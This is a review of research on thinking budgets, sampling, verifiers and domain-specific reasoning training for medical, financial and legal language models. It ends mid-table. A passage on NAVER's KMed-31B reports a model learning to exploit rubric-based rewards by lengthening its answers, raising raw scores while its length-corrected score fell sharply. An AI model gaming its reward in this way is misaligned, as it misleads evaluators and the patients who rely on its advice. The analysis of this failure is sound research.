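Models with medical training generally beat general-domain models on the question-answering benchmarks, except for the newer Qwen3 and gpt-oss. On MedCalc-Bench, the medical models were generally less accurate than the general-domain models, but their scores still improved with a longer thinking limit.

Oh and colleagues suggest that medical training focuses on clinical knowledge and neglects the numerical procedures that MedCalc-Bench tests. They caution that this does not mean the training damaged the models' reasoning. The general group also includes newer models, so the fairest comparison would pair each medical model with the general model it was built from.

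### A misleading physician

In another experiment, Oh and colleagues added a false hint to each question. GPT-4o picked the most plausible wrong option, and the prompt presented it as a colleague's opinion, for example "Comment from another expert physician: I am confident the answer is A." The colleague was either a novice or an expert, and sounded either hesitant or confident.

The researchers tested only HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1, each with about 7 billion parameters. The hints generally lowered both models' accuracy, and the effect depended heavily on whether the colleague was an expert. On MedQA, extra computation brought accuracy back to about its level without a hint, but on MedXpertQA a substantial gap remained. HuatuoGPT-o1 recovered best with a mixture of sequential and parallel scaling, and m1 with a limit 16 times as long.

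Every hint in this experiment was wrong, so a model that ignored all colleagues would have done best. In a hospital, an expert's opinion is usually informative, and a model that is unsure of its own answer should give it some weight. Testing whether these models defer too much would also require correct hints. Still, anyone who puts a tentative diagnosis in a prompt risks misleading the model if the diagnosis is wrong. Newer models can also be misled while thinking, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by false medical context.

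### The useful length of medical thinking

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, looked for the point at which longer thinking stops helping. They collected 196,000 medical questions and removed every question that either of two general Qwen2.5 models could answer. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote chains of thought for the rest, and they kept about 23,000 that led to the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on either all of these or a varied selection of 1,000.

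The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers ten test sets, including MedQA and MedXpertQA.

| Model | Average | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 61.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to think step by step | 53.4 | 64.5 | 13.2 |
| m1-7B, 1,000 examples | 57.8 | 71.0 | 16.3 |
| m1-7B, 23,000 examples | 60.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told to think step by step | 61.0 | 74.9 | 14.6 |
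| m1-32B, 1,000 examples | 68.2 | 83.5 | 25.5 |

The m1 models became more accurate as the thinking limit rose to about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that, the gains levelled off, and accuracy sometimes fell. Huang and colleagues treat 4,000 tokens as the best limit for medical reasoning, but the figure may reflect m1's training data. Most of the reasoning chains it learned from were around 1,000 tokens long, and few were longer than 3,000. The mathematical model s1 learned from chains of about 2,500 to more than 15,000 tokens. A medical model trained on longer chains might benefit from more than 4,000 tokens.

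Forcing m1 to keep thinking by adding "Wait" brought little improvement and sometimes led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. For example, m1 was asked which structure stops kidneys that are fused at their lower ends from rising to their normal position. It first gave the correct answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When forced to think again, it recalled false anatomical details and changed its answer.

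Another case depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 examples wrote the longest chain of thought and still failed. The other two m1 models recalled the fact and answered correctly after fairly short reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that missing or wrong medical knowledge is the main obstacle to further gains from thinking.

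Zhao and colleagues' theorem predicts this for information-limited questions. However, the evidence covers only selected cases, with no count of how many errors came from missing knowledge. It is also unclear from a failed chain of thought whether the model lacked the fact or stored it but could not retrieve it. The scores give more general support. With the same 1,000 training examples, the 32B model scored 10.5 points higher on average than the 7B model. Larger models store more facts, although they may also reason better.

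### A formula for thinking budgets

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, tried to predict accuracy from model size and thinking budget. They tested Qwen3 and distilled R1 models on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. Seven specialties each had one set for attending physicians and a harder one for chief physicians, and the last set covered research on kidney disease. They limited thinking to 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, or set no limit.

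Accuracy generally rose quickly up to 256 tokens and slowly after 512. Thinking added 15 to 20 points for the smaller models and 5 to 10 for the larger ones. Bi and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

accuracy = 0.08 × ln(thinking tokens + 1) + 0.12 × ln(billions of parameters) + a constant for each dataset

The formula does not match these results. Going from no thinking to 256 tokens should add 0.08 × ln(257) = 0.44, or 44 percentage points, which is more than twice the largest reported gain for thinking of any length. Going from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters should add 59 points, but in the paper's own example, the chief physicians' questions on heart disease, the larger model scored 17.5 points higher than the smaller one (62.5% versus 45%).

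A mistake about the logarithm's base would explain only part of this. With base-10 logarithms, 256 tokens would add 19 points, which is plausible for a small model, but the difference in size would still add 26. The formula also gives models of every size the same benefit from thinking, although one of the paper's main findings is that small models benefit more.

The raw answers raise another problem. One question asks for the ABCD score, which estimates the risk of stroke after a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. The patient is a 68-year-old man with diabetes whose right side goes weak for two or three minutes at a time.

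1. An age of 60 or over gives 1 point.
2. His blood pressure, 135/85, is below the threshold of 140/90 and gives none.
3. Weakness on one side gives 2 points.
4. Episodes shorter than 10 minutes give none.
5. Diabetes gives 1 point, for a total of 4.

The largest Qwen3 model answered 6 without thinking and 4 with 128 or more tokens of thinking. Written steps should help on this kind of question. But without thinking, four of the six Qwen3 models selected five or all six of the options. If the marking program counted such answers as wrong, part of the measured gain comes from models selecting only one option, which a clearer prompt might also achieve.

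On another question, about the cause of a patient's nerve damage, the largest Qwen3 model answered correctly with 0, 64 and 128 thinking tokens. It then listed four options at 256 tokens and three at 512, and answered correctly again at 1,024. Averaging results over many questions hides these reversals.

The R1 models had no built-in budget, so Bi and colleagues let each one write a full chain of thought and then cut it to length. The first 64 tokens of a chain that runs to thousands may contain little more than a restatement of the question. This probably makes short budgets look worse than they would for a model given its budget in advance.

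The broad shape of the curve, with large early gains and small later ones, is believable and agrees with the other studies. The coefficients are not reliable enough to plan a hospital's budget. Gains slowed after about 512 tokens in this study and after about 4,000 for m1, so there is no common figure for how much thinking is useful on medical questions.

The studies also differ on which models benefit most from longer thinking. Oh et al. and Huang et al. found larger gains in larger models, whereas Bi et al. found larger gains in smaller ones. The choice of questions may explain this difference. Bi et al.'s largest model scored 70% to 88.5% on the attending physicians' questions, which left it less room to improve, while even m1-32B answered only a quarter of the MedXpertQA questions correctly.

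### Can repeated sampling replace reasoning training?

A general model that stops after 1,000 tokens can still use more computation by answering the same question many times, which is called parallel scaling. Oh and colleagues recommend this for general models in medicine, but they tested it only on two reasoning models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared four general models with five reasoning models on eight tasks: two sets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), calendar planning, mazes, spatial relations and two hard computational problems. None of the tasks was legal, medical or financial.

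Reasoning models did better on all eight tasks when each model answered once. The researchers then gave every model five attempts and measured coverage, the score a model would get if a perfect checker chose its answer from the five. GPT-4o's coverage came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average single-attempt score on GPQA, and within 5.5 points on spatial relations. On mathematics and the two computational problems, the weakest model's coverage was still far below the best model's single-attempt score.

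The two tasks on which GPT-4o nearly caught up are multiple-choice, which probably inflates its scores. GPQA has four options, so five random guesses will include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The mathematics and computational problems have far too many possible answers for guessing to help much. A close result on GPQA therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o worked out the answer in one of its five attempts. Most medical and legal exams have the same weakness as tests of coverage.

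More sampling did help on one open-ended task, the travelling salesman problem, in which a model has to find the shortest route through a set of points. With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o's score on an easy set of 100 problems rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1's, but its score on a hard set hardly improved. The 95% is achievable in practice because a program can measure every proposed route and keep the shortest valid one, but no equivalent program exists for checking a diagnosis.

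The GPQA results also suggest that thinking is less effective in some sciences than in others. The reasoning models used more tokens on chemistry and biology than on physics but scored lower on both. Across models, token use was a poor predictor of accuracy. On AIME 2025, R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their average scores were within 3 points.

Repeated sampling can bring a general model close to a reasoning model on some tasks when a perfect checker chooses the answer. Balachandran and colleagues did not test whether it can do so for professional work, where a checker would be imperfect or missing.

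### Choosing an answer without a checker

A model can also read several of its own answers and write a new one that combines them, a method called aggregation. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?* (ICML 2026) measured how much headroom this method recovers. Headroom is the difference between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its coverage over eight.

| Kind of task | Share of headroom recovered |
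|---|---|
| Finding evidence with tools | 57% |
| Structured reasoning, such as mathematical proofs | 48% |
| Medical reasoning without tools | 21% |

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly on one attempt and 80% correctly at least once in eight attempts. The headroom is the 30-point difference. Recovering 48% of it would raise accuracy to 64%, while recovering 21% would raise it to 56%. The medical tasks had about as much headroom as the others, so a lack of right answers among the eight attempts does not explain the low figure.

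The paper attributes the difference to what the attempts contain. Two unfinished proofs may each supply a step that the other lacks, and two searches may find different documents, so a combined answer can be better than either attempt alone. Two medical answers more often give competing interpretations of the same symptoms. If one attempt diagnoses a blood clot and another pneumonia, the model has to choose between them without any new information. Giving the model tools improved its medical answers, but aggregation remained weak.

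Lucky guesses may also contribute. If a medical question has few options, some of the right answers among eight attempts will be right by chance, with reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones.

Researchers can instead train a separate model as the checker. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs on the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Two designs judged a chain of thought as a whole, and two judged it step by step. Within each pair, one gave only a score and the other wrote a critique first.

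In mathematics, step-by-step scoring beat scoring the whole chain, as earlier studies had found. Across the 14 subjects, step-by-step scoring had no advantage, and the most reliable design wrote a critique and then scored the whole chain. The two designs that wrote critiques also did clearly better than the others on MedQA and on LEXam, a set of law exam questions.

Long chains of thought are a particular problem for step-by-step checkers. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and rejects the whole answer if it rejects any step, a correct chain of 10 steps has an 82% chance of passing (0.98¹⁰), but a correct chain of 50 steps has only a 36% chance. Such a checker also penalises reasoning models for making a mistake and then correcting it, which they often do. Training these checkers requires a label for every step. Expert labels are expensive in law and medicine, so developers often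 have a language model write them, and it makes errors too.

The critiques were a better check than a simple score but took about a hundred times as long to produce. Lee and colleagues still recommend them for medicine and law, where reliability matters more.

A checker's training subjects also matter. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a small Llama model wrote 16 answers to each question from a US bar exam. A checker trained on many subjects chose a right answer 62.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for one trained on mathematics, each with its best scoring rule. Skill at checking mathematical arguments evidently carries over only partly to law.

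### Sequential and parallel scaling by difficulty

Oh and colleagues also compared the methods of adding computation with each other, again using the 7B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1.

| Benchmark | HuatuoGPT-o1 | m1 |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (easy) | accuracy fell with more revisions; parallel scaling did better | same |
| MedQA and MedBullets (intermediate) | little gain from revisions or a longer limit | best with an equal mix of revisions and parallel answers |
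| MedXpertQA (difficult) | about the same with every method | best with revisions only |
| MedCalc-Bench (difficult) | revisions helped, but one long chain was best | same |

They recommend parallel scaling for easy tasks and sequential scaling or a longer limit for difficult ones. Voting works well on easy questions because the most common answer is usually right.

The loss from revising easy answers is harder to explain with standard models of test-time scaling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, use one formula for both sequential and parallel scaling:

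performance after N attempts or revisions = maximum × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

Here p is the chance that one more attempt or revision produces the right answer. Each addition brings a smaller gain than the last, so predicted performance levels off. It never falls, because Wang and colleagues assume that a model keeps a right answer once it has found one. They tested the formula on mathematics and GPQA with two small distilled R1 models. The medical results contradict the assumption. On PubMedQA, m1's coverage rose with more revisions while its accuracy fell, so it was finding right answers and then replacing them with wrong ones.

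A small change to the model explains this. Suppose each round of revision corrects 10% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. On an easy benchmark where 75% of answers are right, a round corrects 2.5% of all answers and spoils 3.75%, so accuracy falls by about 1 point. On a hard benchmark where 20% are right, it corrects 8% and spoils 1%, so accuracy rises by 7 points. Revision can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones even if the language model revises both equally well.

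In Microsoft's experiment, the sequential method could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, because its critic had access to the correct answer and triggered a revision only when the model was wrong. Even then, neither method was always better. GPT-4o gained more from parallel attempts on AIME and more from revisions on the easy travelling salesman problems.

The evidence for sequential scaling on difficult medical questions is weak. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the 7B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1 scored only 15% and 16% on MedXpertQA, where guessing would score 10%. Only m1 got its best score with revisions, and that score was only slightly higher than with a longer limit alone. Larger models, which know more of the answers, might respond differently.

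In practice, the choice between parallel and sequential scaling may depend on how much time is available. A model can write several answers at once, but each revision has to wait for the previous one. Oh and colleagues therefore suggest parallel scaling for emergency departments and sequential scaling for complex cases that can wait. A hospital that pays by the token still pays for every parallel answer.

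## Whether reasoning training carries over to specialist fields

Users can change how long a model thinks, but the developer chooses the problems it trains on. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Such training might help a model calculate that the graphic designer can deduct 4,500 for nine months of ownership, but it can't teach the model her country's five-year rule. This section therefore asks separately whether training on mathematics and science helps in other fields, and whether training on a field's own problems adds more.

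### From science and mathematics to other subjects

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) breaks down s1's results by subject on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. This later version of s1 was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English chains of thought about mathematics and science from DeepSeek-R1. The paper compares s1 with its base model to measure the effect of this training, and raises the thinking limit to measure the effect of more computation.

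| Subject | s1 compared with its base model | Effect of a thinking limit above 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | large gains | +11.5 points |
| Business | slight gain | +3.2 points |
| Medicine | up to nearly 10% lower | +0.8 points at 4,000 tokens, −2.0 at 8,000 |

The benefit was largest in the subjects s1 had trained on. Part of the 11.5-point gain probably comes from the low starting limit, since 500 tokens would cut off many calculations. Medical questions need fewer successive steps, so the same limit would affect them less.

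The drop in medicine is harder to explain. Training on a thousand examples is unlikely to have erased much medical knowledge, and s1 kept most of its ability in other languages. Longer reasoning may instead have made it miss questions that its base model answered correctly right away. The choice of training questions seems to matter, because m1, trained from the same Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 medical examples, scored 7.5 points above its base on a different set of medical tests.

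These figures may come from a small number of questions. For science and mathematics, s1 improved from 56.5% to 76.1% in Bengali and from 82.6% to 95.7% in Swahili. All four percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 46. If the medical sets are about as small, a 10% drop in one language means four or five fewer correct answers.

Training and thinking time can also have opposite effects. On a test of food customs around the world, s1 did better than its base model, but its accuracy fell as its thinking limit rose.

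### General reasoning models on financial tests

Finance involves more calculation than medicine, so training on mathematics might help more. *DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared general and reasoning models on three financial tests. CFLUE contains questions from mock exams for Chinese financial qualifications, and FinQA asks for figures calculated from English company reports. CCC consists of real customer-service conversations at a financial firm, and the model must decide whether the agent broke the compliance rules.

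The table shows accuracy in percent for three models of the same size from the Qwen2.5 family. DeepSeek trained the second on 800,000 examples, mostly of general reasoning. Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba trained the third on financial reasoning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DianJin-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFLUE | 78.0 | 78.5 | 86.7 |
| FinQA | 79.5 | 77.0 | 80.8 |
| CCC | 56.5 | 52.0 | 96.0 |
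| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 81.0 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.0 | 63.6 | 58.6 |

General reasoning training brought large gains in mathematics and science but almost none in finance. This finding is somewhat uncertain because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and another model, QwQ-32B, are listed with identical CCC, MATH-500 and GPQA scores, which may be a copying error.

*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on a separate set of five financial tests, where R1's distilled models had lower average scores than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The difference was 7.6 points at 7 billion parameters, 5.2 at 14 billion and 1.4 at 32 billion. DeepSeek made the smallest distilled model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which may explain why it trailed by the most. It made the other two from versions without Alibaba's instruction training,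 so they may not have seen some financial examples that the ordinary models had.

R1 itself did better than V3 on CFLUE (86.6% against 75.1%) and CCC (67.5% against 57.5%), but slightly worse on FinQA (79.8% against 81.3%). The FinQA difference is about 18 questions out of 1,147 and could be due to chance. Errors in FinQA may also hide a real advantage for R1, since most of the strong models scored between 77% and 81%, and Tang and colleagues had to revise 14% of the questions in a dataset derived from it.

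Zhu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning models do not always do better on financial tests. R1 does much better than its distilled models, perhaps because it is far larger and has more financial knowledge to reason with.

### How developers build specialist reasoning models

Most specialist reasoning models are first trained to imitate a stronger model's correct chains of thought on questions from their field. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning.

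HuatuoGPT-o1's developers rewrote medical exam questions as about 40,000 open-ended problems, each with one correct answer. GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought for each problem and also served as the verifier, comparing the result with the correct answer. If the result was wrong, GPT-4o had to go back, try another approach or correct its work. HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from the successful chains and then practised on further problems, with the verifier's decision as the reward. The 8-billion-parameter version gained about 8.5 points over its Llama base on medical benchmarks.

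DianJin-R1's training set has about 38,000 examples: 32,000 from CFLUE, 4,900 from FinQA and 1,800 from CCC. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains of thought for the CFLUE and FinQA questions, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-4o checked the answers and, where a reference explanation existed, whether the reasoning agreed with it. Reinforcement learning then used 4,096 CFLUE questions on which all three attempts had failed. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 11 points over its base model on both CFLUE and FinQA, and the 32-billion-parameter version gained 9 points on CFLUE and 1 on FinQA. Both gained 39.5 points on CCC.

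**Fin-R1.** Liu and colleagues collected 60,091 examples from ten financial datasets, again with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. A larger Qwen model checked the answers and scored the reasoning on seven criteria, such as consistency and relevance. Fin-R1 was trained on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, which raised its average score from 65.6% to 75.2%.

**Legal-R1** is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on legal chains of thought in Chinese and English, also written by DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with other models, but this does not show how much the legal training added to its base model. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a similar method, prompting R1 for a rigorous step-by-step deduction on each legal multiple-choice question.

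Imitating R1 is also risky in law, because R1's legal reasoning sometimes relies on outdated statutes or invented facts. Checking final answers removes many bad reasoning chains, but a chain with a false step can still reach the right answer. DianJin-R1's additional check against reference explanations is a useful safeguard.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in Fin-R1

Liu and colleagues also trained two partial versions of Fin-R1, one with only reinforcement learning and the other with only imitation. The table shows accuracy in percent. Ant-Finance tests Chinese financial knowledge, and TFNS tests whether a model can identify the sentiment of financial tweets.

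| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Ant-Finance | TFNS | Finance-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.0 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| Imitation only | 73.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 61.4 | 71.9 |
| Fin-R1 (both) | 76.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 75.2 |

Imitation produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning alone added 2.2 points and could make the model's writing incoherent. One question asked for the price-to-earnings ratio of a company with a profit of 2 million yuan, 500,000 shares and a share price of 40 yuan. Earnings are 4 yuan a share, so the ratio is 10. The model trained only by reinforcement learning wrote "apple banana" in the middle of its reasoning and answered 4. The model trained only by imitation calculated 10 but gave 100 as its final answer.

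Fin-R1's largest gains were on FinQA and ConvFinQA, which require calculations from financial reports. On Ant-Finance, it scored 4 points lower than its base model, even though its training included 1,548 examples from that dataset. This resembles the pattern in s1, where calculation improved and recall sometimes got worse.

All five tests come from datasets that also supplied training examples, so the results do not show how well Fin-R1 handles unfamiliar financial work. Fin-R1 scored higher than its teacher, R1, on FinQA (76% against 71%) and ConvFinQA (85% against 82%), but with about a hundredth of R1's parameters, it is unlikely to be better at financial reasoning in general. It had probably learned how questions in these datasets are worded and which figures are expected in the answers.

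### Learning a company's rules

Zhu and colleagues measured each dataset's contribution by training a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of the datasets, before any reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | CFLUE | FinQA | CCC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
| CFLUE | 75.1 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| CFLUE and FinQA | 75.2 | 80.9 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
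| CFLUE and CCC | 75.2 | 71.8 | 95.0 | 76.3 |
| All three | 75.5 | 80.3 | 93.0 | 74.9 |

Training on CFLUE improved results on every test, so reasoning training on one kind of financial question carries over to others. Training on FinQA or CCC mostly improved results on that dataset's own test. Adding FinQA raised the FinQA score by 9 points but left the CCC score almost unchanged, and adding CCC raised mainly the CCC score.

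About half of the conversations in CCC contain a violation, so a model that guesses would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored exactly 50%, and the untrained Qwen models did only slightly better. After training on 1,800 examples, DianJin-R1 scored about 95%.

That large gain may not reflect better reasoning, because Zhu and colleagues got the same result without any reasoning training. They turned the company's guidelines into a flowchart and had Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, check one condition at a time. Its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 95.0%. The model could apply the company's rules once it had them in a usable form, so the original questions seem to have been largely information-limited.

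DianJin-R1 needs one call per conversation, while the flowchart needs about eight. This makes DianJin-R1 cheaper to run, but whenever the rules change, the company may have to retrain it instead of editing the relevant condition in the flowchart.

Reinforcement learning had a similarly narrow effect. Training on only Chinese multiple-choice questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's CFLUE score by 4.8 points but lowered its FinQA score by 2.6. Zhu and colleagues suspect the difference in language is responsible. The difference in format may also matter, because FinQA requires a number instead of a choice between options.

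### A current medical model

KMed-31B, which the Korean company NAVER described in November 2026, starts from a much stronger base model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. With thinking on, Gemma already answers 94% of MedQA questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement on ordinary medical exams.

NAVER divided medical work into four kinds: open-ended exam questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnoses from case reports, and consultations with patients or clinicians. For each kind, it trained a separate copy of Gemma 4. The copies for the first three learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the known answer. A consultation has no single correct answer, so that copy went through three steps:

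1. It imitated 50,000 responses that Kimi-K3, a larger model, had written to simulated consultations.
2. It practised on 10,000 consultations, and a language model scored each response against a list of criteria written in advance.
3. It practised on another 2,000, with criteria that a language model wrote after comparing its responses with those of four other models.

NAVER then trained a single model to combine what the separate copies had learned, once as a thinking version and once as a non-thinking version. It left out the open-ended exam questions for the thinking version. The table gives scores before and after the medical training. Both HealthBench tests use physicians' criteria, and the other four are multiple-choice.

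| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.0 → 41.9 | 23.8 → 51.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.9 → 50.2 | 42.0 → 59.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 53.9 → 56.3 | 58.6 → 58.6 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 75.9 → 76.1 | 78.0 → 77.9 |
| NEJM AI QA | 75.5 → 78.0 | 79.5 → 79.8 |
| MedQA | 93.1 → 94.4 | 94.4 → 94.4 |

The training that produced KMed-31B raised scores on HealthBench Hard by 27.7 points with thinking on and 18.9 points with it off, so most of the improvement did not require a separate chain of thought. The training also made thinking more useful for consultations. Turning it on added less than 1 point before training and almost 10 points afterward.

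In thinking mode, none of the multiple-choice scores changed by more than 0.3 points, although the training included thousands of multiple-choice questions and diagnoses. Scores on MedQA were already near the maximum, but those on MedXpertQA were well below it. The non-thinking version improved by up to 2.5 points on these tests and closed about half the gap to the thinking version on MedXpertQA. It may have learned to give some answers directly that Gemma 4 could already reach by thinking. The training does not seem to have added much of the medical knowledge that these exams test.

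### Longer answers and higher scores

In NAVER's breakdown of HealthBench Hard, the non-thinking version's score for taking account of context rose by 27 points and its score for completeness by 24, but accuracy rose by only 9 and communication quality fell by 3. In many of the simulated consultations, the patient or clinician had left out important details. NAVER had told Kimi-K3 to ask about such gaps and check for mistaken assumptions, and KMed-31B learned to do the same.

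Asking about a patient's other medicines before recommending a drug is a real improvement, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure it. But KMed-31B also writes longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench's length correction subtracts about 0.8 points on the Hard test for every 100 characters above 2,000. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters without thinking, so its score falls by roughly 16.5 points. Correcting both models' scores shrinks its gain over Gemma 4 from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty is smaller, the gain falls from 12.3 points to 8.9.

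The correction may be too harsh if the extra text helps the patient. Another NAVER experiment is stronger evidence that a model can learn to exploit the marking. NAVER trained two versions of the thinking copy for consultations, using the same kind of criteria but different rewards. One received credit for each criterion separately, while a judge gave the other a single score for the whole answer.

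| Reward | HealthBench Hard | After length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each criterion | 56.2 | 3.8 |
| One overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 |

When the reward gave credit for each criterion, the model's answers were about twice as long as when it was rewarded with an overall score. Its raw score was almost 6 points higher, but its corrected score was 28 points lower. NAVER chose the overall score as the reward for KMed-31B, although the raw results favored credit for each criterion.

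Training for consultations can also make a model worse at exams. NAVER cites ConRub-Med, a project that trained Qwen3-32B with criteria-based rewards. The model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, while its accuracy on MedXpertQA fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. NAVER trained separate copies for different tasks partly to avoid this.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Some of the gains seem to come from better reasoning. DianJin-R1-32B's added training data included no general mathematics or science, yet the model scored 7 points higher than its base on MATH-500 and almost 14 points higher on GPQA. Training on financial exams can't have taught it graduate-level physics, so it probably learned a general habit of working through problems at greater length. Qwen3.8-27B already used long chains of thought, but its GPQA score still rose from 81.3% to 89.7% after NAVER applied its medical training.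 Medical knowledge might explain part of that gain, since GPQA includes biology and chemistry.

In law, missing knowledge seems to be a larger obstacle. The *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes trying R1's distilled models on extracting legal facts and finding that they didn't understand law well enough. The full R1 had similar problems. The developers therefore began by training their model on simple questions about the text of statutes, such as what Article 1 of China's Criminal Law says.

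Xu and colleagues found that models with better recall of Chinese statutes tended to get higher ratings for their reasoning about legal cases. They suggest that good legal reasoning depends on both legal knowledge and general reasoning ability. For example, a model that knows the relevant rule in 60% of cases and applies it correctly in 90% of those will reach the right answer by reasoning in 54% of cases. Perfect reasoning would raise this to only 60%, while knowing the rule in 90% of cases would raise it to 81%. The correlation is weaker evidence than this arithmetic, because large, recent models tend to be better at both recall and reasoning. The study's two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were also its two highest-rated models.

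A model trained on chains of thought learns knowledge and reasoning together. If it imitates R1's explanation of how a bond is taxed, it learns the tax rule as well as the order of the steps. To measure the effect of the reasoning alone, a developer could train one copy of a model on R1's full chains and another on the same questions with only the relevant rules and final answers. The developer would then have to test both copies on questions from a source that neither had seen. None of the experiments on DianJin-R1, Fin-R1 or KMed-31B makes this comparison.

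## Open-ended professional work marked against expert criteria

Most exam questions have one right answer, so a program can mark them against a key. A letter advising the graphic designer about her van has no such key. An exam version of her question would leave out the school run and ask only for the figure, 3,600.

The exam version of a task might overstate the value of thinking, because it tests calculation but not judgement, and reasoning training mostly rewards calculation. It might also understate that value, because a model gets no credit for using its thinking time to notice practical details such as the school run, and the best models have almost no room left to improve on exams such as MedQA. The format clearly affects the results. KMed-31B's medical training raised its HealthBench scores far more than its exam scores, and the models in *ActuBench* ranked differently when Schmidt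 removed the answer options.

### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces the key with a list of criteria that an expert writes for one particular question. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, applied this method to law and finance. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. Each criterion in their rubrics has a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights reward things a good answer should contain, and negative weights penalise things it should not. A judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

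score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of all positive weights

A model's overall score is the average over all questions, or zero if that average is negative.

Here is an invented rubric for the designer's question, applied to two answers. The first answer states only that she can deduct 3,600. The second discusses the school run at length but doesn't account for her owning the van for only nine months, so all its figures are a third too high.

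| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the price over five years | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Counts only April to December | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Deducts only the business share | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Explains that the school run makes the share uncertain | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Gives the deduction for at least two possible shares | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Recommends a mileage log | +3 | 0 | +3 |
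| Presents a disputed share as settled | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Discusses leased vans, which are irrelevant | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 21 | 30 |

The positive weights add up to 40, so the first answer scores 52.5% and the second 75%. An exam would have marked the first right and the second wrong. An accountant who checks the arithmetic anyway might well prefer the second answer, but the designer would file an incorrect tax return using it.

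Akyürek and colleagues reserve weights of 8 to 10 for criteria that an answer must meet to be adequate. But the formula adds up the weights, so an answer can fail one of these criteria and make up the loss by meeting several minor ones.

### Legal and financial tasks in PRBench

PRBench has 600 financial and 500 legal tasks, with 19,356 criteria in total. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks based them on their own work or on clients' questions. In one financial task, the user wants to keep a liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after government bond prices fall, without a forced sale of assets. The criteria include giving the formula for the ratio (10 points), at least three numerical warning signs (10 points), and at least two tactics for timing payments (7 points).

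Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. OpenAI's o4-mini marks the work. Scale AI reports that the model's decisions match those of human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agree with each other (79.6%).

The hard subsets contain the 300 financial and 250 legal tasks with the lowest average scores among the first 20 models tested. In November 2025, GPT-5 Pro led with 0.39 on the hard financial tasks and 0.37 on the hard legal ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 on the full sets. Scale AI found that models followed instructions well but were weak at handling uncertainty. Handling uncertainty includes stating assumptions and asking for missing facts, which an exam would not test.

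The current leaderboard for the full legal set allows some comparisons between general and reasoning models from the same company. Scores are in percent.

| General model | Score | Reasoning model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
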